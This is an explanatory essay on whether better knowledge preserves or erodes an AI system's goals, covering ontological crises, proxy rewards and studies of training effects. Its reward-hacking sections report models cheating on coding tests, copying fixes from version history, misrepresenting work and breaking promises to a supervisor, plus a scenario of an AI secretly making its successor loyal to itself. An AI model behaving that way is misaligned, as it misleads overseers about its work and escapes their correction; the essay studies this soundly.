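Some people draw a much broader conclusion. Gillis, in *The Orthogonality Thesis Ontological Crises*, argues that an AI has to be open to changes in its values if it is to do pioneering science. An AI firmly committed to making paperclips, a stock example of an arbitrary goal, couldn't carry out inquiry that radical, so people would probably notice its growth in time to stop it. The general argument behind this has four premises and a conclusion:

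- An agent's goal ranks outcomes as its current ontology describes them.
- Large advances in knowledge replace that ontology.
- The old goal doesn't rank outcomes as the new ontology describes them.
- No translation between the two ontologies is uniquely correct.
- Therefore, an agent that keeps learning must eventually lose its goal or change it, and an agent that keeps its goal must stop learning.

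Even if the argument is sound, it applies only to discoveries that replace an ontology. Most learning, such as finding out that a road is closed, doesn't do that.

The lack of a uniquely correct translation also matters little for diamonds. Only about one carbon atom in a trillion is carbon-14, so two diamond makers that disagreed about how to treat it would do almost the same things. The choice can matter much more for other concepts. Arbital compares carbon-14 to chimpanzees, which have some of the mental abilities that make people matter to us but not others. Two reasonable ways of redefining "person" in terms of those abilities could lead to very different treatment of chimpanzees.

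The premise that advances in knowledge replace the old ontology is doubtful too. An agent could keep its atomic model and add the nuclear one. It would gain information without losing any, and could still count carbon atoms as before. But it would need the nuclear model for some predictions, such as how much of its carbon-14 will decay into nitrogen, and it would have to connect those predictions to the atomic model to evaluate them. Good's theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent can make this connection, because the proof assumes that it can assign a value to every option after every possible discovery.

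A commenter on the forum post *Ontological crisis in humans* argues that a goal about things in an agent's old model of the world was always indirectly about the world itself, because the world determined that model in a specific way. On this view, an agent that has learned nuclear physics can work out what its old model would have shown in a given situation and apply its old goal to that.

This works for ordinary diamonds, but an agent that wanted whatever its old model would have counted as diamond would also be satisfied with a good enough fake. Goals defined by the agent's own sensory input avoid ontological crises altogether, but De Blanc raises the similar objection that the input is only a proxy for what the designer wants, and the agent may learn to manipulate it.

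### Goals that the agent learns

Better knowledge can also make a goal more precise. Chemists kept talking about carbon after physicists discovered the nucleus, and counting protons gave them a stricter test for it. A commenter on Arbital's page thinks learned goals would usually benefit in this way. In the commenter's view, the problem arises only because people who read the diamond example are tempted to write a goal by hand in a fixed ontology, which everyone already agrees won't work. An agent that has learned from experience what a programmer is can still find programmers the same way under a new theory of physics. More likely, its beliefs about what "programmer" refers to will adjust along with its beliefs about physics.

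Members of LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality, have disagreed about whether this is good news. One side argues that as training improves the concepts in a world model, any goal stated in those concepts improves too. The other side accepts that a better model makes it possible in principle to state a goal closer to what people value, but doubts that anyone could find the right concepts inside a large neural network and attach a goal to them. The first side concedes that the improvement isn't automatic, because something has to locate the concept again each time the model changes.

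That concession leaves the two sides fairly close. A better model may contain a more exact concept of diamond, but it will also contain a more exact concept of "things the trainers called diamond", which includes their mistakes. Mislabelled examples fit the second concept better, so better knowledge helps the agent pursue the intended goal only if training picks out the concept of diamond.

### Which concepts survive?

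Designers could also choose goals whose concepts are likely to survive. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove when a concept in one model must have a counterpart in another. They assume that both models make the same predictions about two parts of the world, such as two regions of a gas, and that each model contains hidden quantities that fully explain how the two parts are related. A quantity that explains this in the first model can always be computed from the second model's hidden quantities, whatever they are, only if each part alone determines it, because the second model might use the complete state of one part as its hidden quantity.

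Temperature approximately meets these conditions. It can be determined from any region of the gas, and once it is known, the details of one region are almost no help in predicting those of another. De Blanc's agent could therefore expect the concept of temperature to carry over to quantum physics even if the concept of atoms doesn't.

The theorem still holds approximately when its conditions are only nearly met. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch almost always has the same majority, so seeing it leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. Any hidden quantity that fully explains the link between the batches must then determine that majority to within about 0.12 bits.

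The guarantee covers only matters that the old theory predicted as well as the new one does, and many concepts don't meet its conditions. The guarantee is also only that a translation exists, so the agent still has to find it.

Researchers have also looked for stable concepts in trained networks. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and gives similar lists to inputs it treats as similar. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, networks converge on the same representation of reality as they become more capable. If so, a goal stated in an advanced network's concepts might need little translation later.

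*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that the usual measures exaggerate this convergence. Longer lists look more alike by chance, and researchers often report only the best match among many pairs of layers, which favours networks with more layers. The team estimated the similarity due to chance by shuffling the inputs. After they corrected for it, most of the convergence in the overall arrangement of inputs disappeared. Networks still became more similar in which inputs they place nearest to each other, but not in how far apart they place them.

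*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes the dispute to different standards of agreement. The hypothesis is that representations agree in the strictest sense, but the evidence for it comes from shared neighbours, one of the weakest kinds of agreement. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. If only neighbours are stable, a goal such as "more things like these" may carry over better than one that depends on an exact boundary.

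*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) is more sceptical, concluding that the similarity that remains between language models after training comes from shared design and shared data, and isn't evidence of a common model of reality. On one measure of similarity, where 1 means identical, untrained models scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612. But Gröger and colleagues found this measure, among others, to be inflated, so the gap between the two scores may partly reflect the measure.

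All these studies compare different networks, whereas an ontological crisis happens to one agent as it learns. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) comes closer to that case by comparing one small language model at three points in its training, after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Some features of the model's internal activity lasted throughout. Many that responded to particular words faded, and detectors for more abstract grammatical categories replaced them, even after the model's accuracy had stopped improving. A goal defined in terms of a feature that faded would no longer have referred to anything the model represented. But these are features of grammar, and nobody had given the model a goal that depended on them.

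### Souls, selves and gods

In *Ontological crisis in humans*, Wei Dai imagines a robot that collects loose change around its owner's house. Its goal refers to everyday objects such as coins. A prankster replaces its world model with one based on particle physics, and the robot crashes because it can't find any coins in a list of particles.

Dai thinks people face a similar problem. Our everyday models divide the world into ourselves, other people and mere matter, and our aims depend on that division. To be selfish, for example, a person only has to treat whatever is labeled "self" differently from everything else, but physics has no such label. People avoid the robot's fate because they keep the everyday model and use physics only when they need it. One commenter reports having no trouble eating apples after learning that they are made of atoms.

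Dai doubts that this would still work if people could make exact copies of themselves. A man who wanted only his own comfort would then face the same tie as the agent with two identical rooms, since no fact about the copies would show which one he should care about.

People sometimes lose a concept that their aims depend on. LessWrong's reference page *Ontological crisis* calls loss of faith in God a clear example, because a believer's goals can suddenly seem obsolete or even meaningless. Dai disagrees, arguing that a world with people and no gods is very similar to a world with both.

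How much a person's aims change when they stop believing in God probably depends on the role God played in those aims. Someone who helped the poor out of sympathy, and also thought God approved, can keep that aim. If someone's only principle was to obey God, that principle no longer favours any act over another. Someone who put God's wishes far ahead of every other concern will start to act on those other concerns instead.

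Another commenter describes two weeks of depression after giving up the belief that the universe has a meaning. The commenter then decided that caring about things didn't require such a meaning, and reports loving life more than before. This is one person's account, and people who never recovered may be less likely to post about it on a forum.

### Experiments on belief in free will

Psychologists have tried to weaken belief in free will and measure the effects. In 2008, Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler had some participants read a passage by the biologist Francis Crick arguing against free will, while others read a passage from the same book that didn't mention it. Those who read the argument believed less in free will and cheated more.

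*Many Labs 5* repeated this experiment with 621 people and found no significant difference in cheating. But the texts hardly changed anyone's belief in free will, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when people lose that belief. Participants who believed less in free will were no more likely to cheat.

*Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022) combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. On average, the arguments lowered belief in free will by 0.29 standard deviations. The table shows their effects on behaviour, also in standard deviations.

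| Behaviour | Experiments | Average effect | After correction for bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antisocial behaviour | 23 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Cheating | 8 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Conformity | 6 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Punishing others | 9 | −0.15 | 0 |

Only the effect on antisocial behaviour was statistically significant before the correction. Small experiments tended to find larger effects than big ones, which often happens when small experiments that find no effect go unreported. The correction is meant to remove this bias, but it is unreliable with so few experiments, especially for the last three rows. Genschow and colleagues therefore found no good evidence of an effect on behaviour, but they didn't rule one out.

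Other research supports this. *Are post-error adjustments influenced by beliefs in free will?* (Eben, Chen and colleagues, 2020) failed to replicate a finding that reading Crick's argument makes people slow down less after a mistake. *Are Free Will Believers Nicer People?* concludes from four studies that they are probably not nicer. But *Free to be Healthy?* found that people who believe more strongly in free will tend to have healthier habits, and *It Is Belief in Dualism, and Not Free Will* found that the best predictor of helping others was the belief that the mind is separate from the body. Neither correlation shows that people would change their behaviour if they lost the belief.

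These experiments are a weak test of whether better knowledge undermines people's aims. Philosophers still disagree about free will, so the participants' beliefs may not have become more accurate. The change was also small, and even smaller when researchers measured it after another task. Most everyday aims, such as helping a neighbour, don't depend on free will.

The aim of punishing wrongdoers because they freely chose to do wrong depends on free will, so it should be among the first to weaken when people doubt free will. Participants who had read arguments against free will punished slightly less, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

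## Better knowledge in the service of the wrong goal, and the case of human evolution

An agent can keep the same goal as its beliefs improve and still disappoint its designer if the goal was wrong from the start. Suppose a delivery company wants parcels to reach its customers. It can't check every doorstep, so it scores its planning software by how many parcels the drivers scan as delivered each day. At first the software knows only the usual route. Then it learns about the traffic and finds a quicker one. Later it learns that the scanner works anywhere on the customer's street, so drivers can save time by leaving the parcels at the corner, where thieves take most of them.

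| Plan | Parcels scanned (proxy goal) | Parcels that reach customers (intended goal) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual route | 80 | 80 |
| Quicker route | 90 | 90 |
| Leave parcels at the corner | 100 | 40 |

As the software learns, scans rise from 80 to 90 to 100, while parcels that reach customers rise from 80 to 90 and then drop to 40.

Suppose the company could instead score the software by the number of parcels that reach customers. With the same discoveries in the same order, the software would deliver 80, then 90, then 90 again. It would know about the scanner trick but have no reason to use it. Learning about the trick therefore doesn't make either goal harder to pursue. It reduces deliveries only because the software is choosing plans by how many scans they produce.

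Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the company's goal differs from the software's. Hiding the fact about the scanner from the software would save 50 parcels a day. But hiding the traffic from it would lose 10 a day, and the company would have to know in advance which facts were dangerous. If the company can score the software on the right goal, it doesn't need to hide any facts.

### Experiments with proxy rewards

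Reward hacking occurs when a system earns a high score by exploiting a gap between the score and what its designers wanted. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how this changes as agents become more capable. They built nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to a pandemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They mainly varied the size of the agents' neural networks. With five of the nine proxies, the agents earned a low true reward, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly at a certain network size.

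One of the traffic proxies shows how this happens. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Agents with small networks let a car merge onto the highway, which slightly slowed the cars behind it. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp and left it there. This can earn a higher reward even though the stopped car never finishes its journey. If nine cars travel at 100 km/h and one stands still, their average speed is 90 km/h, which is higher than if all ten travelled at 85.

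Greater capability doesn't always make an agent with a flawed proxy do worse on the true goal. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded a pilot for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's ordinary score. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so they usually did better on both rewards.

A larger network does not necessarily have more accurate beliefs, and only one of the tests directly improved what an agent could observe. In the pandemic simulation, Pan and colleagues increased the rate of random testing, which gave the agent better information about how many people were infected. Its proxy reward covered infections and the severity of restrictions but left out their political cost. With more testing, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell slightly. Of their results, this comes closest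 to the claim that better beliefs do harm, but the effect was small, and the agent had no reason to avoid a cost missing from its reward.

Other experiments use learned rewards. Developers often train a language model with a reward model that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a system optimises such a prediction too hard. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy models on its choices. As a system's answers scored higher with a proxy model, their gold score rose at first and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls this second stage overoptimisation, in which more proxy reward means less true reward.

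In the simplest method, the system writes n answers and keeps the one the proxy model scores highest. The gold score then follows this curve:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here, d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the system would originally have written, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β is how quickly the improvement wears off. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4 and a gold score of 1.25, almost exactly the peak. Choosing the best of 60,000 gives a d of about 3.2, and the gold score drops to 1.16.

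Gao and colleagues also found that training proxy models on more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. So more knowledge about the intended goal helped when it was in the part of the system that sets the goal.

They then compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, expecting the larger one to overoptimise faster. But the gold scores of both models peaked at almost the same d, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The larger model gave better answers overall, though it gained less from the optimisation. This shows that a more capable system doesn't always exploit a flawed reward more than a weaker one, though two sizes are too few to establish a general rule.

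### Reward hacking in recent models

Tests of coding ability give language models many chances to cheat. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 attempts that had earned full marks on five sets of tasks. They used language models as judges and counted a violation only if there was evidence that the agent had deliberately exploited the test or misrepresented its work in a way relevant to its grade. The table shows the share of passed tasks that had a violation on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of repairs to real software.

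| Developer | Earliest model | Next model | Latest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The usual trick was to copy the original programmers' repair from the project's version history. This requires knowing how version histories work, so better knowledge may have contributed to the rise. But nothing suggests that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra knew less about version histories than earlier models did, so ignorance probably doesn't explain the fall.

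Luo and colleagues don't attribute the fall to better alignment either. They didn't hold the test conditions constant, and the later models may have had less access to the history. The later models also passed fewer tasks. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer than Fable 5, which had cheated on 12 of those 13. But on the 36 tasks both models passed, the violation rate fell from 67 to 11 per cent.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, also found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other publicly tested model. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

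A cleaner way to measure cheating is to set tasks that no honest agent can pass. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for existing coding problems so that they contradicted the written instructions. For example, a test might require a program that recognises prime numbers to reject 7. The researchers told the models to follow the written instructions, so any pass meant the model had cheated. GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of one set of difficult tasks. More capable models generally cheated more on these tasks, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7.

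The same study also gave the same models different instructions. On one set of simpler problems, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time with loose instructions, but only 1 per cent of the time with instructions to stop and explain if a test was wrong. The change made no significant difference to its success on the ordinary problems. Since GPT-5 had the same training and knowledge in both conditions, most of this cheating was due to how it understood its task. Stricter instructions were much less effective on the difficult tasks, where they lowered GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66 to 54 per cent.

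Sometimes instructions don't help. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces a test by METR in which the reward hacking rate was 80 per cent with the original prompt. The rate was 70 per cent when the prompt included "Please do not reward hack" and 95 per cent when it included a request for methods the task's designer had probably intended.

Other comparisons include capable models that cheat less. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of tests by Anthropic, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5 per cent of impossible coding problems, compared with 45 per cent for the less capable Opus 4.6. When the models were told not to cheat, the rates fell to 20 and 37.5 per cent. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at 88.5 per cent of tasks and never cheated, while GPT-4o succeeded at 79.5 per cent and cheated on 0.9 per cent. *Hack-Verifiable Environments*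 (2026), which tested models on 21 games with planted loopholes, found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 best combined little cheating with many honest wins. It also found that a model's behaviour with one kind of loophole didn't predict its behaviour with another.

Training seems to affect cheating more than model size does. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a version of the language model DeepSeek-V3 that its developers trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites cheating rates of 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It presents this as suggestive evidence about one family of models and does not claim a general effect of scale.

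*Countdown-Code* (2026) trained three models the same way and found that reinforcement learning increased cheating in all of them. The paper concludes that larger models and models specialised for coding are more vulnerable. But the models had 7, 7 and 8 billion parameters, too small a range to show much about the effect of size.

### Does reality correct beliefs but not goals?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a general argument for expecting an AI system's knowledge to improve faster than its goals. He writes in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster, that "when you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions."

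Suppose the delivery software believes that a bridge is open when it is closed. The drivers arrive late, the score drops, and training corrects the belief. There is only one right answer about the bridge, and the error would cause trouble whether the software cared about scans or about customers. But if the software cares about scans, leaving parcels at the corner causes nothing it would count as a failure. Many goals would have produced the same behaviour in training before the software discovered this trick. Yudkowsky concludes that once an AI system becomes very capable, its abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour will.

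The argument also applies to systems that can change themselves. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, from the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes a hypothetical AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. If it keeps predicting experiments wrongly, it has a reason to fix how it predicts, because accurate predictions help with almost any goal. When it examines its goal, it finds nothing to fix, because it judges the goal by whether it leads to giant cheesecakes, and wanting them does.

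This argument is about a system drifting away from what its designers want. It doesn't support the idea that knowledge makes a system worse at pursuing its own goal, because it depends on the assumption that knowledge makes the system better at doing so. An AI that became less effective as it learned would be much less dangerous and would have less reason to correct its beliefs.

Critics reply that training feedback corrects goals too. If half of a system's training examples reward honesty and the other half reward correct answers about chemistry, a lie lowers its score just as a mistake about chemistry does. The feedback can also become more detailed as the system improves, so a system that has learned not to lie can then learn when tact is appropriate.

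Yudkowsky answers that the feedback is itself a proxy. People who rate answers make systematic mistakes, and a system can learn those too, as it would if it learned the concept "things the trainers called diamond" instead of "diamond". Feedback also can't distinguish a system that values honesty from one that is honest only because raters reward it, until the two behave differently. Supporters of the argument add that a system with half the skills it needs keeps failing until it learns more, but nothing pushes a system with half the right goals to acquire the rest.

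Both sides are partly right. Feedback does seem to change what systems pursue, since cheating rates changed after reinforcement learning. But a company has to design the feedback on goals and can leave things out, while facts about chemistry stay the same whether or not anyone checks them. Correcting goals therefore depends more on the designer than correcting beliefs does, though a designer who notices an error can still fix it.

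A second reply is that a better model of people helps a system do what they want. People can object to making a deadly virus without knowing how to make one, so a system can learn what people object to long before it is able to do those things. If its goal is to respect their wishes, it can apply what it knows to new situations and ask when it is unsure. In the delivery example, knowing that customers hate walking to the corner would help software whose goal was to please them.

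Software whose only goal was scans could use the same knowledge to pick the customers least likely to complain. Understanding what people want is therefore useful to a system whatever its goal, but it improves the results for people only if the system already aims at something close to what they want. For example, when the proxy models of Gao and colleagues were trained on more comparisons, they represented the intended goal better, and optimising them did less harm.

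### Reproduction and contraception

Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution. For millions of years, natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, through their bearers' own children and those of close relatives. Biologists call success by this measure inclusive fitness. Natural selection produced humans, who used their intelligence to invent contraception. Yudkowsky compares natural selection to the training of an AI system and inclusive fitness to the goal of that training. If the comparison holds, humans became much more knowledgeable and much worse at what they were "trained" to do.

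The knowledge that led people to have fewer children can't have been knowledge of how evolution works, because family size began to fall before anyone had worked that out. In France, births per woman began to decline in the late eighteenth century, and Darwin didn't publish *On the Origin of Species* until 1859.

Modern technology didn't start the decline either. French couples relied mainly on withdrawal and abstinence. White women in the United States had an average of about seven children in 1800 and just over two in the mid-1930s, before the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960. The average then rose above 3.5 in the late 1950s, although people still knew how to prevent pregnancy. Contraceptive knowledge made small families easier to have, but people used it according to how many children they wanted. Doctors also use much of the same biology to help infertile couples conceive.

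It also matters whose goal suffered, because natural selection isn't an agent and doesn't want anything. The agents are people, who want sex, company, children to love and enough money to raise them. If a couple wants two children and an active sex life, contraception helps them get both. For most of history, people who pursued sex usually had children, just as the software in the delivery example usually delivered parcels when it pursued scans. In both cases, the goal can be achieved without the result that used to accompany it.

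Learning about evolution hasn't made people adopt inclusive fitness as a goal. If it had, men would pay large sums to donate sperm. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* explains that people use the values they already have to decide whether to change them, and that most would rather love a few children than spend their lives in donor clinics. The example therefore supports the claim that an agent can understand the process that shaped it without adopting that process's "goal", but it doesn't show that knowledge weakens the goals an agent already has.

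Some people dispute that humans have failed by evolution's standard. The world's population has grown from about one billion in 1800 to more than eight billion, largely because better farming and medicine kept more children alive. Overall, knowledge has greatly increased the number of copies of human genes, so it is hard to call humans a reproductive failure. That success may not last, since women in more than half of the world's countries now have too few children to replace the population.

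Population isn't quite the right measure, though, because biologists usually define fitness relative to other members of the same species. If every couple went from six surviving children to two, the population would grow more slowly, but no couple's genes would have gained on any other's. A whole species can't succeed or fail at relative fitness, so both sides of this dispute are arguing about something else. Individuals can fail at it, since someone who chooses to have no children usually leaves fewer copies of their genes than they could have. If the desire for children is partly genetic, selection will provide some correction by making that desire more common, but only over many generations.

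### Is evolution like training an AI system?

Natural selection acts on genes, but people learn most of what they know and want during their own lives. Some critics argue that this makes the usual comparison between evolution and AI training misleading. They liken genes to the code that engineers write before training, which sets up a learning process and specifies what it rewards, and a person's lifetime to the training itself. People alive today learned what to want in a world that already had contraceptives and ice cream, not on the savanna. On this view, the example doesn't show a trained mind's goals failing in a new environment, because each mind trained in the environment where it now lives.

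The comparison also leaves out much of what AI developers can do. Early humans had no concept of a gene, so they couldn't aim at inclusive fitness. Natural selection could only produce cruder desires that happened to lead to reproduction. Developers can describe their goals in words that a language model already understands, provide examples, test the model in unusual situations and retrain it when it misbehaves. These methods don't guarantee success, but they make failure less certain than the comparison with evolution suggests.

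Those who defend the analogy can accept most of this and tell the story differently. In this version, a designer built humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to reproduce. She gave them a taste for sugar so that they would eat ripe fruit, curiosity so that they would explore, and a desire for sex. She tested them in Africa as it was then, and the design worked. She then left them alone until today. When she returns, she finds people drinking cola, exploring imaginary worlds in video games and taking the contraceptive pill. Each person learned from the rewards she chose, but earlier generations had used what they learned to create things she never planned for.

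In this version, lifetimes correspond to training, and AI developers still have reason for caution. A reward that leads to good behaviour in one environment may lead to something else once the learners have changed that environment. Growing knowledge is partly responsible, because it creates options the designer didn't test. How much the designer loses depends on the goal. For example, people still avoid injury and most still love their children, despite cars, cities and other changes.

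The designer in the story was also away for 100,000 years. AI developers can watch what their systems do and, if they notice the problem, change the rewards much sooner. The delivery company would hear from angry customers within a day, but it might take much longer to find out if the software had learned to leave parcels at the corner only when customers were away on holiday.

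## Whether teaching a neural network facts changes what it pursues

Retraining the delivery software changes the numbers inside it, and the same numbers may determine both what it predicts about traffic and how it ranks plans. Decision theory separates the two, as in Good's proof, where learning changes an agent's probabilities but not the value it gives each outcome. Training a neural network doesn't guarantee that separation.

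Suppose a tiny version of the software computes one number, h, for each street and uses it twice. It forecasts a delay of 10h minutes, and it sends the driver to the customer's door if 5h − 4 is above zero and to the corner otherwise. On one street h is 1, so the parcel goes to the door and the forecast is 10 minutes, but the real delay is 7. Training can correct the forecast by lowering h to 0.7, but 5h − 4 then falls to −0.5 and the driver leaves the parcel at the corner, even though no training example involved doors. Training could instead correct the forecast by changing the 10 to a 7, and the parcel would still go to the door. Mixing old examples of door deliveries into the new delay data would have favoured this second correction.

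In a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith contrasts two ways of pursuing a goal. In clean goal-directedness, the goal sits in a "goal slot", and a separate engine, consisting of a world model and an ability to plan, works towards whatever is in the slot. In messy goal-directedness, behaviour comes from a tangle of habits, impulses and rules of thumb, and the system's beliefs, abilities and goals are hard to tell apart.

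Carlsmith illustrates the messy kind, in which values and abilities are tied together, with two applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and plans to donate his wages to animal charities. Fred just enjoys the work. They are equally strong and clever, but Bob will probably do the job worse because his compassion slows him down however hard he tries.

The distinction between clean and messy networks is a matter of degree, and Carlsmith admits to being unclear about exactly how to draw it. Having to handle many different situations favours explicit planning, while having to act quickly in a narrow range of situations favours rules of thumb. A bond trader with good instincts may beat one who reasons through every trade, but the same instincts would fail in another market. If a network were perfectly clean, new facts would change only how it pursued its goal. The messier it is,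 the more an update meant to change its beliefs could also change what it pursues.

### Training on statements alone

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether statements about a behaviour could change how often a model does it. They used a language model to write two large sets of documents about Claude, the company's own model. In one set, Claude exploits flaws in its reward whenever it can, and in the other it never does. Neither set contained a demonstration of the behaviour, and both used words related to it about equally often.

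The team trained several models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that encouraged cheating, such as writing a favourable review of a phone with known faults. The table shows how often the two most capable models cheated.

| Model | Before | After documents in which Claude cheats | After documents in which Claude never cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in a series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
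| A version of Claude Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The results were less consistent in smaller models. The documents about cheating did not raise the rate in one of them, and the documents about never cheating did not lower it in another. The largest model reasoned about maximising its reward in 0.5 per cent of responses before training on the documents and in 7.3 per cent after training on those about cheating. The figure also rose, to 2.2 per cent, after training on those about never cheating, perhaps because some of them explained that following users' wishes is the best way to earn reward.

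Further training, of the kind that turns a raw model into an assistant, undid most of this. In a programming test, attempts to overwrite the grading code had risen from 0.02 to 0.09 per cent, but after this training they fell to zero or close to it. Small increases in milder cheating remained, though some may have been due to chance.

Another of the team's experiments suggests that training can hide such an effect without removing it. After learning to be helpful, some models reasoned very little about reward. The team then trained these models in a simple environment that rewarded cheating. All of them cheated more, but those that had earlier learned from the documents about cheating also reasoned about reward much more often than the others. Hu and colleagues describe their work as preliminary.

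In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied what models learned about AI from the start of training. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. The training data for two of them included extra documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems behave well or badly. They then asked the models to choose between a harmful and a harmless action in thousands of situations. In one, an AI designing its successor could secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action.

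| Text about AI in the training data | Situations the extra documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary web text plus AI systems behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary web text plus AI systems behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The second row is some evidence for a trade-off, since the model that knew less about AI behaved better. But the model in the last row was trained on all the ordinary text and more, and it behaved best, so a model didn't have to know less to behave well.

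Much of the effect survived further training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model from the last row chose the harmful action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained with extra documents about bad behaviour also ended up better than the ordinary-text model, so later training more than cancelled the effect of those documents.

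OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested some of the same documents on a larger model and found much weaker effects. The model, about the size of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, was trained on 340 million tokens of documents about good or bad behaviour, and then on mathematics, coding and reasoning. On multiple-choice questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the documents still had the expected effects, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, models trained on either kind of document behaved as well as or better than a model trained on neither. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may have helped by making good and bad behaviour a more prominent subject.

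### A new goal or a new belief about what is expected

A waiter who hears that her new manager cares more about speed than politeness may become brusque. Her behaviour alone doesn't show whether she has come to value speed or still wants her manager's approval and has learned how to get it.

Beliefs are harder to separate from goals in language models. These models learn by predicting text, and an assistant built from one acts partly by predicting what such an assistant would do. For that assistant, the statement that AI assistants cheat is both a claim about the world and a prediction of what it will do next. Its beliefs about how AI assistants behave are therefore nearly the same thing as its behaviour. According to the theory that the brain's goals are predictions, this is true of belief and behaviour in general.

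*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate the two explanations. The researchers took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that rewarded results and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each snapshot on documents that made opposite claims. One copy learned that the grader, the automatic process that scores its answers, rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other learned the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a tool it needed to finish the task.

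| Snapshot | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The two late copies behaved very differently, but both usually did what they believed the grader wanted. The simplest explanation is that they had the same aim and different beliefs about how to achieve it. The gap between the copies grew from 16 percentage points early in training to 78 points late in training, so the months of reward were the main cause of the change in what the model pursued, and the documents changed only how it acted on that aim.

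A belief can have this effect without any change to the weights. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes a late snapshot that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of data next to the request mentioned a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answered 4.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) observed the opposite. Behaviour changed while the taught knowledge stayed the same. Their models assigned crews to trading voyages in an invented world, where a charter shares out the work by rules that ignore cost. One model trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. When the charter's choice and the cheapest choice later differed, the model followed the charter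 90 per cent of the time.

The team repeated the experiment but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones in which the dispatcher violated the charter by choosing a cheaper crew. The model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. It could still reproduce the rules, and its answers stated a preference for rules over profit about as often as before. Other models, which learned the task by reinforcement learning, sometimes quoted the charter in their reasoning before they picked the cheapest crew. The experiment used a single invented setting, and the team ran most versions only once. But the size of the drop suggests that a few examples of what to do can affect a model's choices more than a great many statements about what to do.

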